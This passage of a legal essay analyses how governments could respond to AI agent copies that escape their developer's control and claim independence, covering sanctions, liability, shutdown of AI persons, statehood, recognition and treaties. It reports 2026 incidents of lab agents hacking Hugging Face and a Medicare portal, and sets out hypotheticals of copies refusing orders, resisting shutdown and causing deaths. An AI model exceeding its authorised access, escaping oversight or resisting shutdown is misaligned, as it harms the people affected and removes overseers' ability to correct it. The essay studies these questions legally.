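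The copies in the test case are more like the upgradable programs than the Tornado Cash pools. Hosting companies can switch the copies off, and the developer presumably still owns the weights. An agent can therefore still be property even if no principal directs it. A large model could not realistically run inside a blockchain program, although agents could keep their money in one that nobody can alter.

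Sanctions might still fail if A is the United States and the developer is American, because there may be no foreign interest in the servers in A for Treasury to block. The copies cannot supply one, because they are not foreign nationals or persons of any kind. The $50 million in cryptocurrency can clearly be owned, but Treasury would also need a foreigner with an interest in it. Treasury might try to list the copies themselves as an "entity", which its regulations define to include a "group". The trial judge in *Van Loon* accepted that Tornado Cash was an entity, and the Fifth Circuit did not decide the question. Treasury would have an easier target in version 3, because B's hosting companies are foreign and own the servers.

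Governments can still charge or arrest the developers of the software, whatever happens to the software itself. American prosecutors charged two of the Tornado Cash developers with money laundering, and Dutch authorities arrested a third.

### Whom governments pursued in 2026

In 2026, laboratories' agents reached real systems without permission. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, and California alleges that about 700 agents took part. American officials directed their response at OpenAI. A coalition of states demanded that the company stop the testing that had led to the attack until it could show that it could test responsibly, according to Reuters' *US state launches probe into OpenAI after AI agent hacks Hugging Face* (2026). On 24 August Alabama announced an investigation under its consumer protection laws. Senator Josh Hawley opened another in September with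 a six-page letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described in MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident*. Although Hawley wrote of "AI models going rogue", he addressed his request for documents to the company.

California went furthest, suing OpenAI on 16 November for unfair competition and public nuisance. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants court orders, the surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 per violation. California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta dismissed what he called "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems run amok" and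 blamed the company's culture. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major laboratory had identified. No court had ruled when the suit was reported.

In the Australian case, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine gained unauthorized access on 18 June to a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance programme. OpenAI discovered this on 11 August but told the government only on 10 September, in an email to a public mailbox, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to Altman directly and warned of legal consequences. His government set up a taskforce to review how it handles such incidents, and began a forensic investigation with help from the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency.

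Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Albanese saying the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". He spoke as if the agent had a will of its own, but he took the matter up with OpenAI. The harm was small. OpenAI said the agent had accessed aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that it had found no evidence of the agent reaching patient records.

No government is known to have sanctioned the agents in either case, charged them with a crime or treated them as an enemy. This is only weak evidence of how a government would treat a claim of independence, because the agents are not reported to have claimed independence from OpenAI. The company was also an obvious principal in both cases, with money and a chief executive whom a government could contact.

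California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* also bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". A Canadian tribunal had reached a similar result without such a statute in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), rejecting the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

If the attack in version 2 happened in California, the families of the 30 dead could sue the developer, and the developer could not escape liability just by showing that the copies had acted alone. The statute still allows other defences, including that the harm was unforeseeable. Blycha and colleagues think this defence is getting weaker, because under common-law rules only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, and published incidents now show agents exceeding their instructions. California also calls the Hugging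 Face attack "entirely foreseeable" in its complaint, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*. A developer that expects to pay for what its agents do has a strong reason to make sure it can switch them off.

### Switching off an agent that has rights

All these powers treat the agent as property. Alexander and Simon argue that the law could allow a shutdown even if it recognized some future AI system as a natural person. They reason that an AI system can resume later if someone has saved its weights and current state, whereas there is no known way to pause a human being without a grave risk of death or brain damage.

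If an AI person had a fundamental right to continue existing, much like the human right to life, deletion would violate it. Suspension would restrict only the system's liberty, and states already restrict human liberty for public safety through quarantine, pre-trial detention and involuntary psychiatric commitment. Humans also have a right to protection from lethal harm. A court would therefore have to balance the two sides' rights and choose the least restrictive measure that kept people safe, so the state could not delete the system if suspension was enough.

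The paper draws its procedure from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), in which the Supreme Court weighed the private interest at stake, the risk of a wrong decision and the government's interest. In an emergency, a trusted monitoring system would suspend the AI person. A board of humans and AI persons would then review the case, with a representative whom the suspended AI person had chosen in advance. The board would have to repeat its review at regular intervals, because an endless suspension amounts to deletion. Deletion itself would require a trial under the standards that apply to the death penalty.

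Alexander and Simon also expect such guarantees to make AI systems less likely to resist being switched off, since they would have less to lose. That holds only if the systems believe the guarantees. A government that fears an agent would be tempted to keep extending the suspension, and the agent could do nothing about it while switched off.

Version 1 of the test case is difficult for this scheme because the copies have harmed nobody. In *O'Connor v. Donaldson* (1975), which the paper cites, the Supreme Court held that a state may not confine a harmless person who can live safely in freedom. If the copies were persons, refusing their developer's orders would not by itself justify suspending them. The government would need evidence that they were dangerous. *Addington v. Texas* (1979) requires such evidence to be clear and convincing for psychiatric commitment.

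Officials might find the evidence in the hospital network, if they could show that patients would die when the copies withdrew their service. But switching the copies off would end the same service, so a proportionate order would have to wait until the hospitals had a replacement.

The 20,000 copies share one set of weights, but each has its own current state. If each copy is a person, the government would have to store 20,000 states and hold 20,000 reviews, or find a lawful way to combine them. The paper suggests that systems may be easier to tell apart if each is a robot whose memory is all in its own body.

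The scheme would also give the most dangerous copies the least protection. Its criteria for personhood include a robust inclination to act morally and the ability to keep promises. The copies in version 1 might conceivably meet these criteria, but those in version 2, which killed 30 people, probably would not. The state could then shut down the version 2 copies as property, without any of these hearings.

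Under current law, the copies would not get a hearing in any version. But in version 1, an American government would have less freedom to act than the developer or the hosting companies. Without a crime, a public nuisance or a foreign threat, the government has no obvious power to make a hosting company drop a paying customer it wants to keep.

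## Whether an artificial population could be a state

A government that wants to switch off agents on its own territory can treat them as somebody's property, but it could not treat a foreign state that way. If the copies in the test case were a state, Article 2(4) of the UN Charter would protect them against force, and other countries' courts would generally have to give them immunity for official acts.

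No treaty with worldwide membership defines a state. Lawyers usually start from the *Montevideo Convention on the Rights and Duties of States* (1933), whose first article lists a permanent population, a defined territory, a government, and the capacity to enter into relations with other states. The textbook chapter *International Legal Persons* notes that only a handful of states are parties to it. Vijai Kumar (2024), in *Challenges Facing the Montevideo Convention on the Rights and Duties of States*, criticizes the criteria as too rigid. But Grimmelmann (2012), in *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law*, notes that no other list is commonly accepted.

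The closest hard case is Sealand, a British wartime platform on concrete legs in the North Sea, seven miles off England. Roy Bates, a former army major, occupied it in the 1960s and proclaimed it a principality. Quimbee's *In re Duchy of Sealand* recounts that a German who had accepted Sealand citizenship later asked the Administrative Court of Cologne to rule that he had lost his German citizenship. In May 1978 the court held that Sealand was not a state. About two decades later, a company called HavenCo put servers on the platform and offered to keep customers' data beyond the reach of national law.

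### Population

It is unclear whether software can count as a population. The number of copies in the test case is large enough, since Tuvalu is a member of the United Nations with about 10,000 people, half as many. The Montevideo Convention does not say that a population must be human, but lawyers who explain its criteria assume it. *International Legal Persons* treats states as one kind of "collectivities of human beings", and lecture notes from TU Dresden define a state's people as a lasting union of human beings. No court is known to have decided whether this assumption is a legal rule, but one probably would treat it as a rule if the copies raised the question.

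If a court did count software as a population, pausing the copies might not matter much, because they can resume later, and a person under anaesthetic is still a resident. Multiplying them is a bigger problem, because a population whose size depends on how much money it has is hard to call permanent. The copies could double their number in an afternoon by renting more servers, and would lose the added copies when the money ran out. If each copy cost $10 a day to run, $50 million would keep 20,000 copies going for 250 days, or 200,000 copies for 25.

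The Cologne court gave less weight to the number of people than to how they lived. It accepted that Sealand had 106 citizens and 30 to 40 permanent residents, although Grimmelmann puts the population at four or fewer for most of its history. According to *Deutsche Rechtsprechung in völkerrechtlichen Fragen 1978* (1980), a survey of German case law, the court held that a handful of individuals on a platform do not form a people unless they share an essentially permanent communal life and a common destiny. Sealand's citizens had mostly joined for business and tax reasons and lived elsewhere.

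The copies might have a stronger claim to a shared destiny than the Sealanders did, because they have the same weights, draw on the same money and could all lose their servers in one police operation. But 20,000 copies of a thermostat program would also share a fate, and the court had in mind people who live together and know that they do. If only a few copies sent the announcement and the rest merely kept running, the copies would lack the communal life the court looked for.

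### Territory

The Cologne court held that only a naturally formed part of the earth's surface can be a state's territory, so a man-made platform like Sealand cannot. Grimmelmann considers this a defensible reading of "territory" but odd in practice, since people had lived on the platform for four decades. In the *Emory International Law Review*, Lyon argues that the law should adapt and that states should recognize Sealand.

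Rented servers would not give the copies territory, because the servers stand on land that belongs to A and B. A lease does not transfer sovereignty, even between governments. The United States has leased Guantánamo Bay since 1903 with complete jurisdiction and control, but the lease leaves ultimate sovereignty with Cuba. A hosting contract gives the copies far fewer rights than that lease gives the United States. Buying the data centre would not help, because a private buyer would own the building but the state would keep its sovereignty over the land.

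The copies might look for somewhere that no state governs. At sea, the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives coastal states exclusive jurisdiction over artificial islands up to 200 nautical miles out. Even before the convention, courts had upheld action against such projects off Florida and off Italy, where the "Republic of Rose Island" was a 400-square-metre platform. Farther out, the convention forbids any state to claim part of the high seas. In orbit, the state that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it. The remaining option is for B to cede an island to the copies, if its constitution allows it.

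International law allows some flexibility about territory, but only for established states. In its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice said that a state which loses one of its constituent elements does not necessarily cease to be a state. Tuvalu might therefore remain a state if it lost its land to the sea, but the copies have never had any land.

HavenCo's history also suggests that territory would help the copies less than they might expect. Most of its potential customers had offices and staff in ordinary countries, where a court could order them to hand over data wherever they stored it. The copies have no offices, so courts could not pressure them directly in this way. But they would still need electricity, network cables and somebody willing to take their money. Grimmelmann notes that Sealand had so few internet connections that other countries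 could easily have blocked them. He quotes HavenCo co-founder Ryan Lackey: "Sovereignty alone has little value without commercial support from banks, etc."

### Government and foreign relations

Most authorities ask whether a government exercises effective public power over its people and territory. The Cologne court also required a state to serve its people's vital needs "from their birth to their death", including education and financial support. Read literally, this requirement could hardly apply to agents that do not need schooling or pensions.

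The copies might govern one another well, sharing out money and settling disputes without human help. They would still lack effective control of a territory, because a hosting company can cut them off and the police can enter the building. In version 3, if B could act against them and chooses not to, the copies exist by B's permission and B is still the government there. If they had seized the data centre and its power supply, and B's forces could not get back in, their claim would be stronger on the facts.

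The copies' claim to statehood would be stronger still if they took control of a town. The town would give them a human population and a natural territory, and the Montevideo criteria do not explicitly require a government to consist of humans. But other states would very probably refuse to recognize it as a state. When the white minority government of Rhodesia declared independence from Britain in 1965, it controlled its territory and ran a working administration. The UN Security Council told states not to recognize it because it denied the majority any say. Software that ruled a town without the inhabitants' consent would face the same objection.

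The capacity to enter into relations with other states requires legal freedom to conduct foreign relations without another state's permission. A province may lack that freedom even if it has excellent diplomats, and the copies' ability to write to a foreign ministry in any language does not establish it. James Crawford, whom Grimmelmann cites, called this capacity a consequence of statehood, not a condition of it, and the Cologne judgment does not mention this capacity.

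### Sovereign without being a state

The Order of Malta, a Catholic order that runs hospitals and relief work, ruled Malta until Napoleon expelled it in 1798. It now has no territory, yet it issues passports and has diplomatic relations with more than 100 states. The Holy See, the central authority of the Catholic Church, lost Rome to Italy in 1870 and had no territory until a treaty created Vatican City in 1929, but it continued to exchange ambassadors during those years.

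An entity can therefore have some rights under international law without land. But both bodies consist of human beings, and both had dealt with governments as sovereigns for centuries before they lost their territory, after which governments chose to continue the relationship. Governments could presumably choose to give an artificial population a similar limited status, including the power to make certain agreements. No known rule forbids this, but the copies would not be entitled to it.

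### What recognition does

Lawyers have two theories of recognition. Under the constitutive theory, recognition by other states creates a state. Under the declaratory theory, an entity becomes a state when it meets the criteria for statehood, and recognition only acknowledges that fact. Most lawyers now accept the declaratory theory, at least as a starting point. It is also the position in Article 3 of the Montevideo Convention, under which a state's political existence "is independent of recognition by the other states".

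If no government recognizes the copies, they are not a state under the constitutive theory, however well organized they are. Under the declaratory theory, statehood depends on meeting set criteria, and the copies fail those on territory and government, and probably the one on population. Both theories therefore lead to the same answer in all three versions of the test case.

The declaratory and constitutive theories would give different answers if B ceded an island and the copies ran it effectively. A declaratory theorist willing to count software as a population would have to call the copies a state, even if no foreign ministry recognized them. Statehood without recognition might bring them little in practice. Somaliland declared independence in 1991 and has had its own government, currency and elections for decades, but no UN member recognized it until Israel did in December 2025.

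Recognition can be implicit, and supporters of an unrecognized entity tend to see it in many official acts. In 1968 an English court dismissed firearms charges against Bates because the statute did not apply on the platform, and Sealand's advocates took this as proof of independence. They made the same claim after Germany sent a diplomat in 1978 to negotiate the release of a man Bates was holding. Grimmelmann rejects such arguments because they treat an isolated act as binding on a government whose officials were not thinking about sovereignty when they acted. By the same reasoning, A would not recognize the copies as a state by discussing the hospital network with them, nor would an A court do so by dismissing a charge against them because they are not persons. A careful government would say at the time that such acts are not recognition.

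### Recognizing a breakaway entity too early

International law forbids a state to recognize a breakaway territory while the parent state still has a real prospect of keeping it, because doing so interferes in the parent's internal affairs. The principle is settled, although states often disagree about when a separation has become final. When France made treaties with the American rebels in 1778, Britain recalled its ambassador and the two countries were soon at war. The United States recognized Panama in 1903, three days after it declared independence from Colombia, and kept Colombian troops from landing to stop the secession. The United States later paid Colombia $25 million to settle the dispute.

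If B recognized the copies as a state whose territory included the data centres in A, it would wrong A in the same way, because A has not come close to losing those buildings.

B is freer to give up its own land. But in version 3 it might have a bad motive for doing so, because it could then describe the attack on A as the act of a new neighbour. If B still supplied the power and controlled the roads, A could fairly reply that the new state was not really independent.

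Recognition is also hard to undo. The Montevideo Convention calls it "unconditional and irrevocable", so a government that recognized the copies to calm a crisis would struggle to treat them as stolen software later.

### Self-determination

The copies could argue that they are entitled to a state even though they do not have one yet. The UN's two human rights covenants of 1966 say that all peoples have the right of self-determination. Applied to the copies, the argument would run:

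1. The copies are a people.
2. A people may secede from a state that does it grave injustice.
3. A has done the copies grave injustice.
4. Nothing short of independence would end the injustice.

No treaty defines a people. Experts convened by UNESCO in 1989 described one as "a group of individual human beings" with common features such as history, language or territory. This working description is not binding, but no well-known alternative includes software. In *Reference re Secession of Quebec* (1998), the Supreme Court of Canada said the meaning of "people" was still somewhat uncertain and did not decide whether Quebecers were one.

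Even a people usually has no right to its own state. The Supreme Court of Canada held that a people normally exercises self-determination within an existing state, through political participation and control over its own development. The court accepted a right to independence for colonies and for peoples under foreign domination. It said it was unclear whether international law also allows a people to secede when its state blocks it from any meaningful self-government. Quebec did not qualify in any case, because Quebecers voted, held high office and governed their own province.

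The idea that grave injustice can justify secession remains a theory. The philosopher Allen Buchanan is its best-known defender, and its supporters often cite Bangladesh, which broke away from Pakistan in 1971 after mass killings by the Pakistani army. Critics reply that most states accepted Bangladesh because it had won with India's help and Pakistan then gave up its claim, so the case does not prove that grave injustice gives a right to secede.

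In its 2010 advisory opinion on Kosovo, which had declared independence from Serbia two years earlier, the International Court of Justice declined to decide whether there is a right to remedial secession. The states that took part disagreed sharply on the question. The court held only that Kosovo's declaration did not violate international law, because general international law "contains no applicable prohibition of declarations of independence" (quoted by Grimmelmann). The copies' announcement therefore probably breaks no international rule either, but that does not give them a right to independence. The court added that some earlier declarations, including Rhodesia's, had been illegal because they were connected with the unlawful use of force or similarly serious violations. That would be a reason for a government to be wary of accepting the copies' claim after the attack in version 2.

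Whether A has done the copies grave injustice depends on whether anyone can wrong them at all. If a copy is only a thing, deleting it may harm its owner but does the copy no injustice. The usual view is that an agent must be able to feel something before anyone can wrong it. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) dispute this. They draw on the political philosopher John Rawls, for whom a person is anyone with two "moral powers": a sense of justice, and the ability to form and pursue an idea of a good life. They argue that an AI system could have both without feeling anything, and that it would then have claims on society as a person does. They do not think current systems have these powers, and expect that developers would have to build them in deliberately.

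If the copies did have these powers, the third premise would be quite strong. A's law would be treating persons as property, which is a grave injustice. A could not defend the law by saying that it denies the copies personhood, because that denial would be part of the complaint. But the fourth premise would still be weak, because A could end the wrong by changing its law to give the copies rights where they are. When the United States abolished slavery, the people it freed were entitled to freedom and citizenship, and providing these did not require a new state. The argument for secession would become serious only if A knew that the copies were persons and persistently refused to change its law.

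### One constitutional order or two

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar ask whether humans and artificial persons would share one constitution or live as two groups under something like Rawls's "law of peoples", his principles for relations between societies. They also ask whether a human could opt in to the artificial persons' constitution, or an artificial person to the human one. They do not try to answer these questions, but they explain why simply extending present rights to artificial persons would not work.

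One reason is that "one person, one vote" assumes people are easy to count. According to the paper, it is unclear how many persons there are in a system that can copy itself and merge the copies. Another reason is that artificial agents may lack the usual motive for cooperating. Rawls assumed that people share a territory, are roughly equal in power and compete for moderately scarce resources, so they all gain from fair rules. Agents that can multiply and persist indefinitely might not need those rules, even if they could follow them.

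A shared constitution could handle the voting problem by fixing the artificial population's share of seats in advance, so that it couldn't gain seats by copying itself. But Howells-Whitaker and Lazar hold that artificial persons would be free and equal citizens, and a fixed share might give each of them much less than an equal vote. Two separate orders would avoid a common election but would still have to share land and electricity. Separate institutions can share territory within one state, as in Belgium, where the Dutch-speaking and French-speaking communities each run their own schools in Brussels. An artificial population could likewise have its own institutions without a border or a seat at the United Nations.

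### Who decides on recognition

In the United States, only the President can recognize foreign states and governments. The Supreme Court held this in *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), relying partly on the President's constitutional duty to receive ambassadors. The case concerned a provision of a 2002 law that let Americans born in Jerusalem have "Israel" recorded as their place of birth, although successive presidents had refused to say which state the city belonged to. The parents of Menachem Zivotofsky, who was born there that year, sued to enforce it. The Court struck the provision down because Congress cannot make the President contradict his own recognition decision in an official document.

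Congress therefore probably could not order a President to recognize an artificial population or forbid him to do so. An exclusion law like Utah's could not bind him either. But the Court refused to give the President general control of foreign affairs. Congress could still refuse to fund an embassy, and the Senate could reject the ambassador.

The recognition power also concerns foreign sovereigns. If the copies' servers were in Virginia, a President who declared the copies a state could not give them the land under the servers. The Constitution gives Congress the power to dispose of federal territory, and the Supreme Court held in *Texas v. White* (1869) that even a state of the Union cannot leave unilaterally. No court has considered a President's attempt to recognize a new state inside the United States, but it would very likely fail.

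In Britain, ministers decide whether to recognize a state under the royal prerogative, the powers that the Crown holds without a statute. The House of Commons voted 274 to 12 in 2014 in favour of recognizing Palestine, but the vote did not bind the government, which recognized Palestine only in September 2025. British courts treat the government's statement on recognition as conclusive, as the UK Supreme Court confirmed in 2021 in a dispute over which of two rival Venezuelan presidents could control gold at the Bank of England. If the copies sued in London as a sovereign state, the judge would ask the Foreign Office whether Britain recognized them, and if the answer was no, their claim to statehood would almost certainly fail.

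## When a government may negotiate, and what an agreement would bind

A government does not have to recognize a group to talk to it. In February 2020 the United States signed an agreement with the Taliban whose title describes the group as an emirate "which is not recognized by the United States as a state". The agreement set a timetable for withdrawing American troops, and the President never sent it to the Senate as a treaty. If A wanted to negotiate with the copies in the test case, it could put a similar disclaimer at the top of every document.

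"Negotiating" can mean any of four acts, which have different legal requirements.

| Act | Who may do it for the government | Status the other side needs | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking | Any official whose superiors and governing statutes allow it | None | Nobody, because neither side has promised anything |
| Ceasefire or safety arrangement | Whoever commands the police, troops or agency that would otherwise act | None, but somebody must be able to make the other side comply | Usually only the two sides, by resuming what they had stopped |
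| Contract | An official with legal authority to spend the money or grant the right | Legal personality | A court |
| Treaty | The body the constitution names; in the United States, the President with the consent of two-thirds of the Senate | The capacity to make treaties, which all states and few other bodies have | Mostly the parties themselves, or an international court if both accept its jurisdiction |

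In version 1 of the test case, A's health ministry could tell the copies that, if they kept the hospital network running, it would not ask anyone to disconnect them for 90 days. The ministry would probably need no new law to make this safety arrangement. But the arrangement would bind very few people, and the hosting companies could still disconnect the copies the next morning. The ministry would therefore want a separate agreement with those companies, which a court could enforce.

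In version 2, after 30 deaths, A would have less freedom to promise restraint. The European Convention on Human Rights requires European governments to protect life. In *Tagayeva v. Russia* (2017), on the siege of a school in Beslan, the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had breached that duty, partly because it had not acted adequately on advance warnings. A ceasefire that left the copies able to cut the power again might breach the same duty. American constitutional law generally imposes no such duty, as the Supreme Court held in *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989).

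### Agreements under the Geneva Conventions

Common Article 3, which appears in all four Geneva Conventions of 1949, sets minimum rules for non-international armed conflicts. It also encourages the parties to bring other provisions of the Conventions into force "by means of special agreements". For example, a government and a rebel army might agree to exchange prisoners or keep fighting away from hospitals.

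Governments worry that signing an agreement with rebels will make the rebels look like a state. The drafters of Common Article 3 of the Geneva Conventions therefore added that applying it "shall not affect the legal status of the Parties to the conflict". The ICRC's *Article 3 common to the four Geneva Conventions of 1949* (2016) discusses this clause, and the Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Legal Status of the Parties to the Conflict* applies the same rule to signing special agreements. A government can therefore sign a special agreement and still prosecute the rebels for rebellion.

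If the copies were a party to an armed conflict, A could agree with them to spare hospitals and power stations without conceding their independence. The article would not apply to version 1, where there is no fighting, but A does not need authority from the Geneva Conventions to talk to the copies. If A's president signed the agreement and then welcomed the copies as a sovereign nation, the welcome could amount to recognition, even though the clause would prevent the agreement itself from doing so.

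In 2016 the Colombian government and the FARC rebels labelled their whole peace accord a special agreement under Common Article 3 and deposited it with the Swiss government, hoping to make it harder for later governments to undo. Much of the accord concerned land reform and elections, which the Geneva Conventions do not cover, and lawyers disagree about whether the label had any effect. They also disagree about which law governs special agreements. *Special agreements as a means of enhancing compliance with IHL* (2015) argues that international law governs them, not the law of the country where the conflict takes place.

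### Treaties and the Lomé ruling

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) defines a treaty, for its own purposes, as a written agreement between states and governed by international law. Article 3 adds that agreements with "other subjects of international law" keep whatever legal force they have. This leaves room for treaties with bodies such as the United Nations or the Holy See, but it does not make anyone a subject of international law, so the copies could rely on it only if they already had that status.

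The leading case on agreements with rebels comes from Sierra Leone. On 7 July 1999, after eight years of civil war, the government and the Revolutionary United Front (RUF) signed a peace agreement in Lomé, Togo, which gave all combatants amnesty. The RUF soon resumed its attacks and, according to the president, abducted more than 500 UN peacekeepers. He then asked the UN to help set up a court. Two defendants, Morris Kallon and Brima Bazzy Kamara, argued that the amnesty barred the court from trying them.

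The defence lawyers said the agreement was a treaty because six states and several international organizations had signed it alongside the RUF, and because Sierra Leone's parliament had ratified it. The Special Court for Sierra Leone (2004) rejected both arguments. The outside signatories were only "moral guarantors" and had taken on no legal obligations. Parliament had ratified the agreement under a constitutional rule that covers agreements which change the law or spend public money, and a state cannot turn a domestic agreement into a treaty by classifying it as one.

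The court accepted that Common Article 3 binds rebels, but it did not think this gave the RUF the capacity to make treaties. No other state had recognized the RUF as a body with which it could have legal relations. The court also distinguished the existence of an armed conflict, which depends partly on how well organized a group is, from the group's capacity to make a treaty, which is a question of law. So even perfect coordination among 20,000 copies would not bring them closer to having that capacity.

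The Special Court for Sierra Leone added that the Lomé agreement could still create binding rights and duties under Sierra Leone's own law. A government can therefore make a binding domestic settlement with a group that has no international status. However, the RUF's members were humans whom domestic law already treated as persons, so the ruling does not show that artificial agents could hold rights under such a settlement.

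Contrary to the court's view of international status, the Dutch jurist Pieter Kooijmans had argued that when a UN representative co-signs a peace agreement, the rebels commit themselves to the UN as well as to their government. His example was Angola, where the Security Council imposed travel sanctions on leaders of the rebel movement UNITA after the movement failed to carry out a 1994 agreement. The court replied that the Security Council had imposed the sanctions under its own UN Charter powers, not as a remedy for breach of the agreement.

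The Special Court for Sierra Leone's *Summary of Decision on Preliminary Motion Based on Lack of Jurisdiction* (2004) records that the amnesty did not prevent the court from trying the defendants for international crimes. If a human had helped the copies in version 2, and the attack was an international crime, A's promise of immunity might also not protect that person from an international court.

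Article 52 of the Vienna Convention makes a treaty void if a state obtained it by threatening or using force in violation of the UN Charter. If A made a deal with the copies because they threatened another blackout, Article 52 would not help A escape it, since the deal would not be a treaty. A would have to rely on domestic rules about duress or refuse to perform. In version 3, if A threatened to bomb B's data centres unless B signed a treaty handing over the servers, Article 52 would make the treaty void unless the threat was lawful, for example as self-defence.

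### Britain's treaties with the Jamaican Maroons

Britain made treaties with people whom its colonial law had counted as property. The Maroons of Jamaica were Africans who had escaped slavery, and their descendants. For decades they raided plantations from mountains that British troops could not control. In March 1739 Colonel John Guthrie, acting in the name of George II, signed a treaty with Cudjoe, who led the Maroons in the west of the island.

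The treaty declared Cudjoe's people free for ever and gave them 1,500 acres. In return, they had to help put down rebellions, fight foreign invaders and hand over future runaways. People who had joined them within the previous two years could go back to their owners with a pardon or stay with Cudjoe. He could punish his people for crimes, but not with death. The colonial assembly later confirmed the terms by statute.

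The Maroons did not need to be free in British law before Britain could sign a treaty with them, because the Crown and the assembly had made the law that counted them as property and could change it as part of the bargain. A legislature could presumably do the same for artificial agents. In the United States it might have to pay the developer, because the Fifth Amendment requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use.

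The Maroons had no effective way to enforce later promises. In 1795 the Maroons of Trelawny Town went to war after magistrates had two of them flogged for stealing pigs. General George Walpole persuaded them to surrender by promising not to send them off the island. The governor, Lord Balcarres, decided that most had surrendered too late for the promise to apply, and in 1796 he shipped more than 500 of them to Nova Scotia. Walpole protested and refused a ceremonial sword that the assembly offered him.

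The analogy fails in two ways. The Maroons were human beings whom the law had wrongly classed as property, whereas nobody has shown that current AI systems have any claim to freedom. The Maroons lived on land that the British could not take from them, while the copies depend on servers that other people own. Even the Maroons did not gain full independence. When the chief of the Maroon town of Accompong claimed sovereignty in 2022, Jamaica's prime minister, Andrew Holness, rejected the claim.

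### American treaties with Native nations

The United States made about 370 treaties with Native nations between 1778 and 1871. They show that a government can make treaties with a nation inside its borders without treating it as a foreign state.

In *Cherokee Nation v. Georgia* (1831), the Cherokee asked the Supreme Court to stop Georgia from abolishing their government and taking their land. They sued there directly, as the Constitution allows a foreign state to do. Chief Justice John Marshall accepted that the Cherokee were a distinct political society that had made treaties with the United States. But he held that they were a "domestic dependent nation" and not a foreign state, so the Court had no jurisdiction.

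A year after the Cherokee Nation's suit failed, a missionary named Samuel Worcester won his. Georgia had imprisoned him for living on Cherokee land without a state licence. In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), the Court relied partly on the treaties in holding that Georgia's laws had no force there. If a government's promises to artificial agents also protected a human or company, that human or company might similarly be able to enforce them when the agents could not.

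Congress ended treaty-making with Native nations in 1871. Members of the House of Representatives resented having to fund treaties that only the Senate had approved, so they attached a clause to a spending bill. Under the clause, the United States would no longer acknowledge any tribe as an independent power "with whom the United States may contract by treaty". Existing treaties remained valid, and later agreements took effect through ordinary statutes. Justice Clarence Thomas has questioned whether the 1871 law is constitutional, since the Constitution gives the President and Senate the power to make treaties. Congress could pass a similar law for artificial agents, but it might face the same objection.

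In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), the Supreme Court held that Congress could override an Indian treaty without the tribe's consent. A tribe may be entitled to compensation, but getting it can take a long time. The Sioux won more than $100 million in 1980 for the Black Hills, which Congress had taken in 1877, but they have refused the money because they want the land.

Native nations governed themselves on their own land long before the United States existed, and their treaties often preserved rights they already had. The copies began as a company's software on servers in A and B. They have no earlier sovereignty to preserve, so this history gives them no right to a treaty. But it does suggest that any treaty with them might offer little protection against a later legislature.

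### Private negotiations and the Logan Act

The developer might want to negotiate before the government does. In the United States, people often cite the Logan Act of 1799 when a private citizen conducts diplomacy. Congress passed it after George Logan, a Pennsylvania doctor and political opponent of President Adams, travelled to France on an unofficial peace mission.

The U.S. Code's *Private correspondence with foreign governments* (2020) makes it an offence for a citizen to communicate with a foreign government or its agent without authority from the United States, if the citizen intends either to influence that government in a dispute with the United States or "to defeat the measures of the United States". A separate paragraph protects citizens who seek redress from a foreign government for an injury it has done them.

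The Act almost certainly does not reach a developer that negotiates with copies running only in the United States, because no foreign government is involved. Its reach is less clear if the copies are abroad. The U.S. Code's *Foreign government defined* (2022) includes any "faction, or body of insurgents" in a country at peace with the United States, whether or not the U.S. government recognizes it. If A were the United States in version 3, a prosecutor could argue that the copies in B were such a faction. A court would probably reject this, since both terms ordinarily describe groups of people and courts tend to read unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favour.

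The developer would run a greater risk if it approached B's government. Suppose A had asked B to shut down the servers, and the developer's chief executive privately urged B to refuse so that the company could recover its model. That would be much closer to the conduct Congress meant to prohibit in 1799.

A conviction would still be unlikely. The U.S. Department of Justice's *The Logan Act* (2020) found only two indictments and no convictions. The first, in 1803, was against a Kentucky farmer who had written a newspaper article favouring an alliance between France and an independent American West. The second, in 1852, was against a businessman who had urged Mexico's president to reject a treaty. The Department nevertheless considers the Act constitutional and enforceable.

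It also describes a separate law that Congress passed in 1863 against corresponding with the "pretended rebel Government" of the Confederacy. This suggests that Congress doubted whether the Logan Act covered domestic rebels, although Secretary of State William Seward had invoked the act two years earlier when he dismissed a British consul for corresponding with them. If artificial agents claimed independence inside the United States, Congress would probably need a new law to stop private talks with them.

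### Material support and ransom payments

The law on material support for terrorism is a more serious risk for private negotiators, because prosecutors use it regularly. It is a crime to knowingly provide money, services, training or expert advice to a group the Secretary of State has designated a foreign terrorist organization. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), an American group wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party to use international law to settle disputes peacefully. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that Congress could forbid even this training, because it might free the party's resources for violence and make the party look more legitimate. People could still speak independently in the party's favour.

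The ban would apply to the copies only after a designation, which the Secretary of State probably could not make. The power covers only a "foreign organization", and the immigration law that grants the power defines organizations in terms of companies, associations and groups of persons. A population with no human members would not easily fit that definition. If a court accepted the designation anyway, a consultant who coached the copies on how to make peace could go to prison. The statute that contains the ban lets the Secretary, with the Attorney General's agreement, approve some training and advice, so the government could authorize a private mediator.

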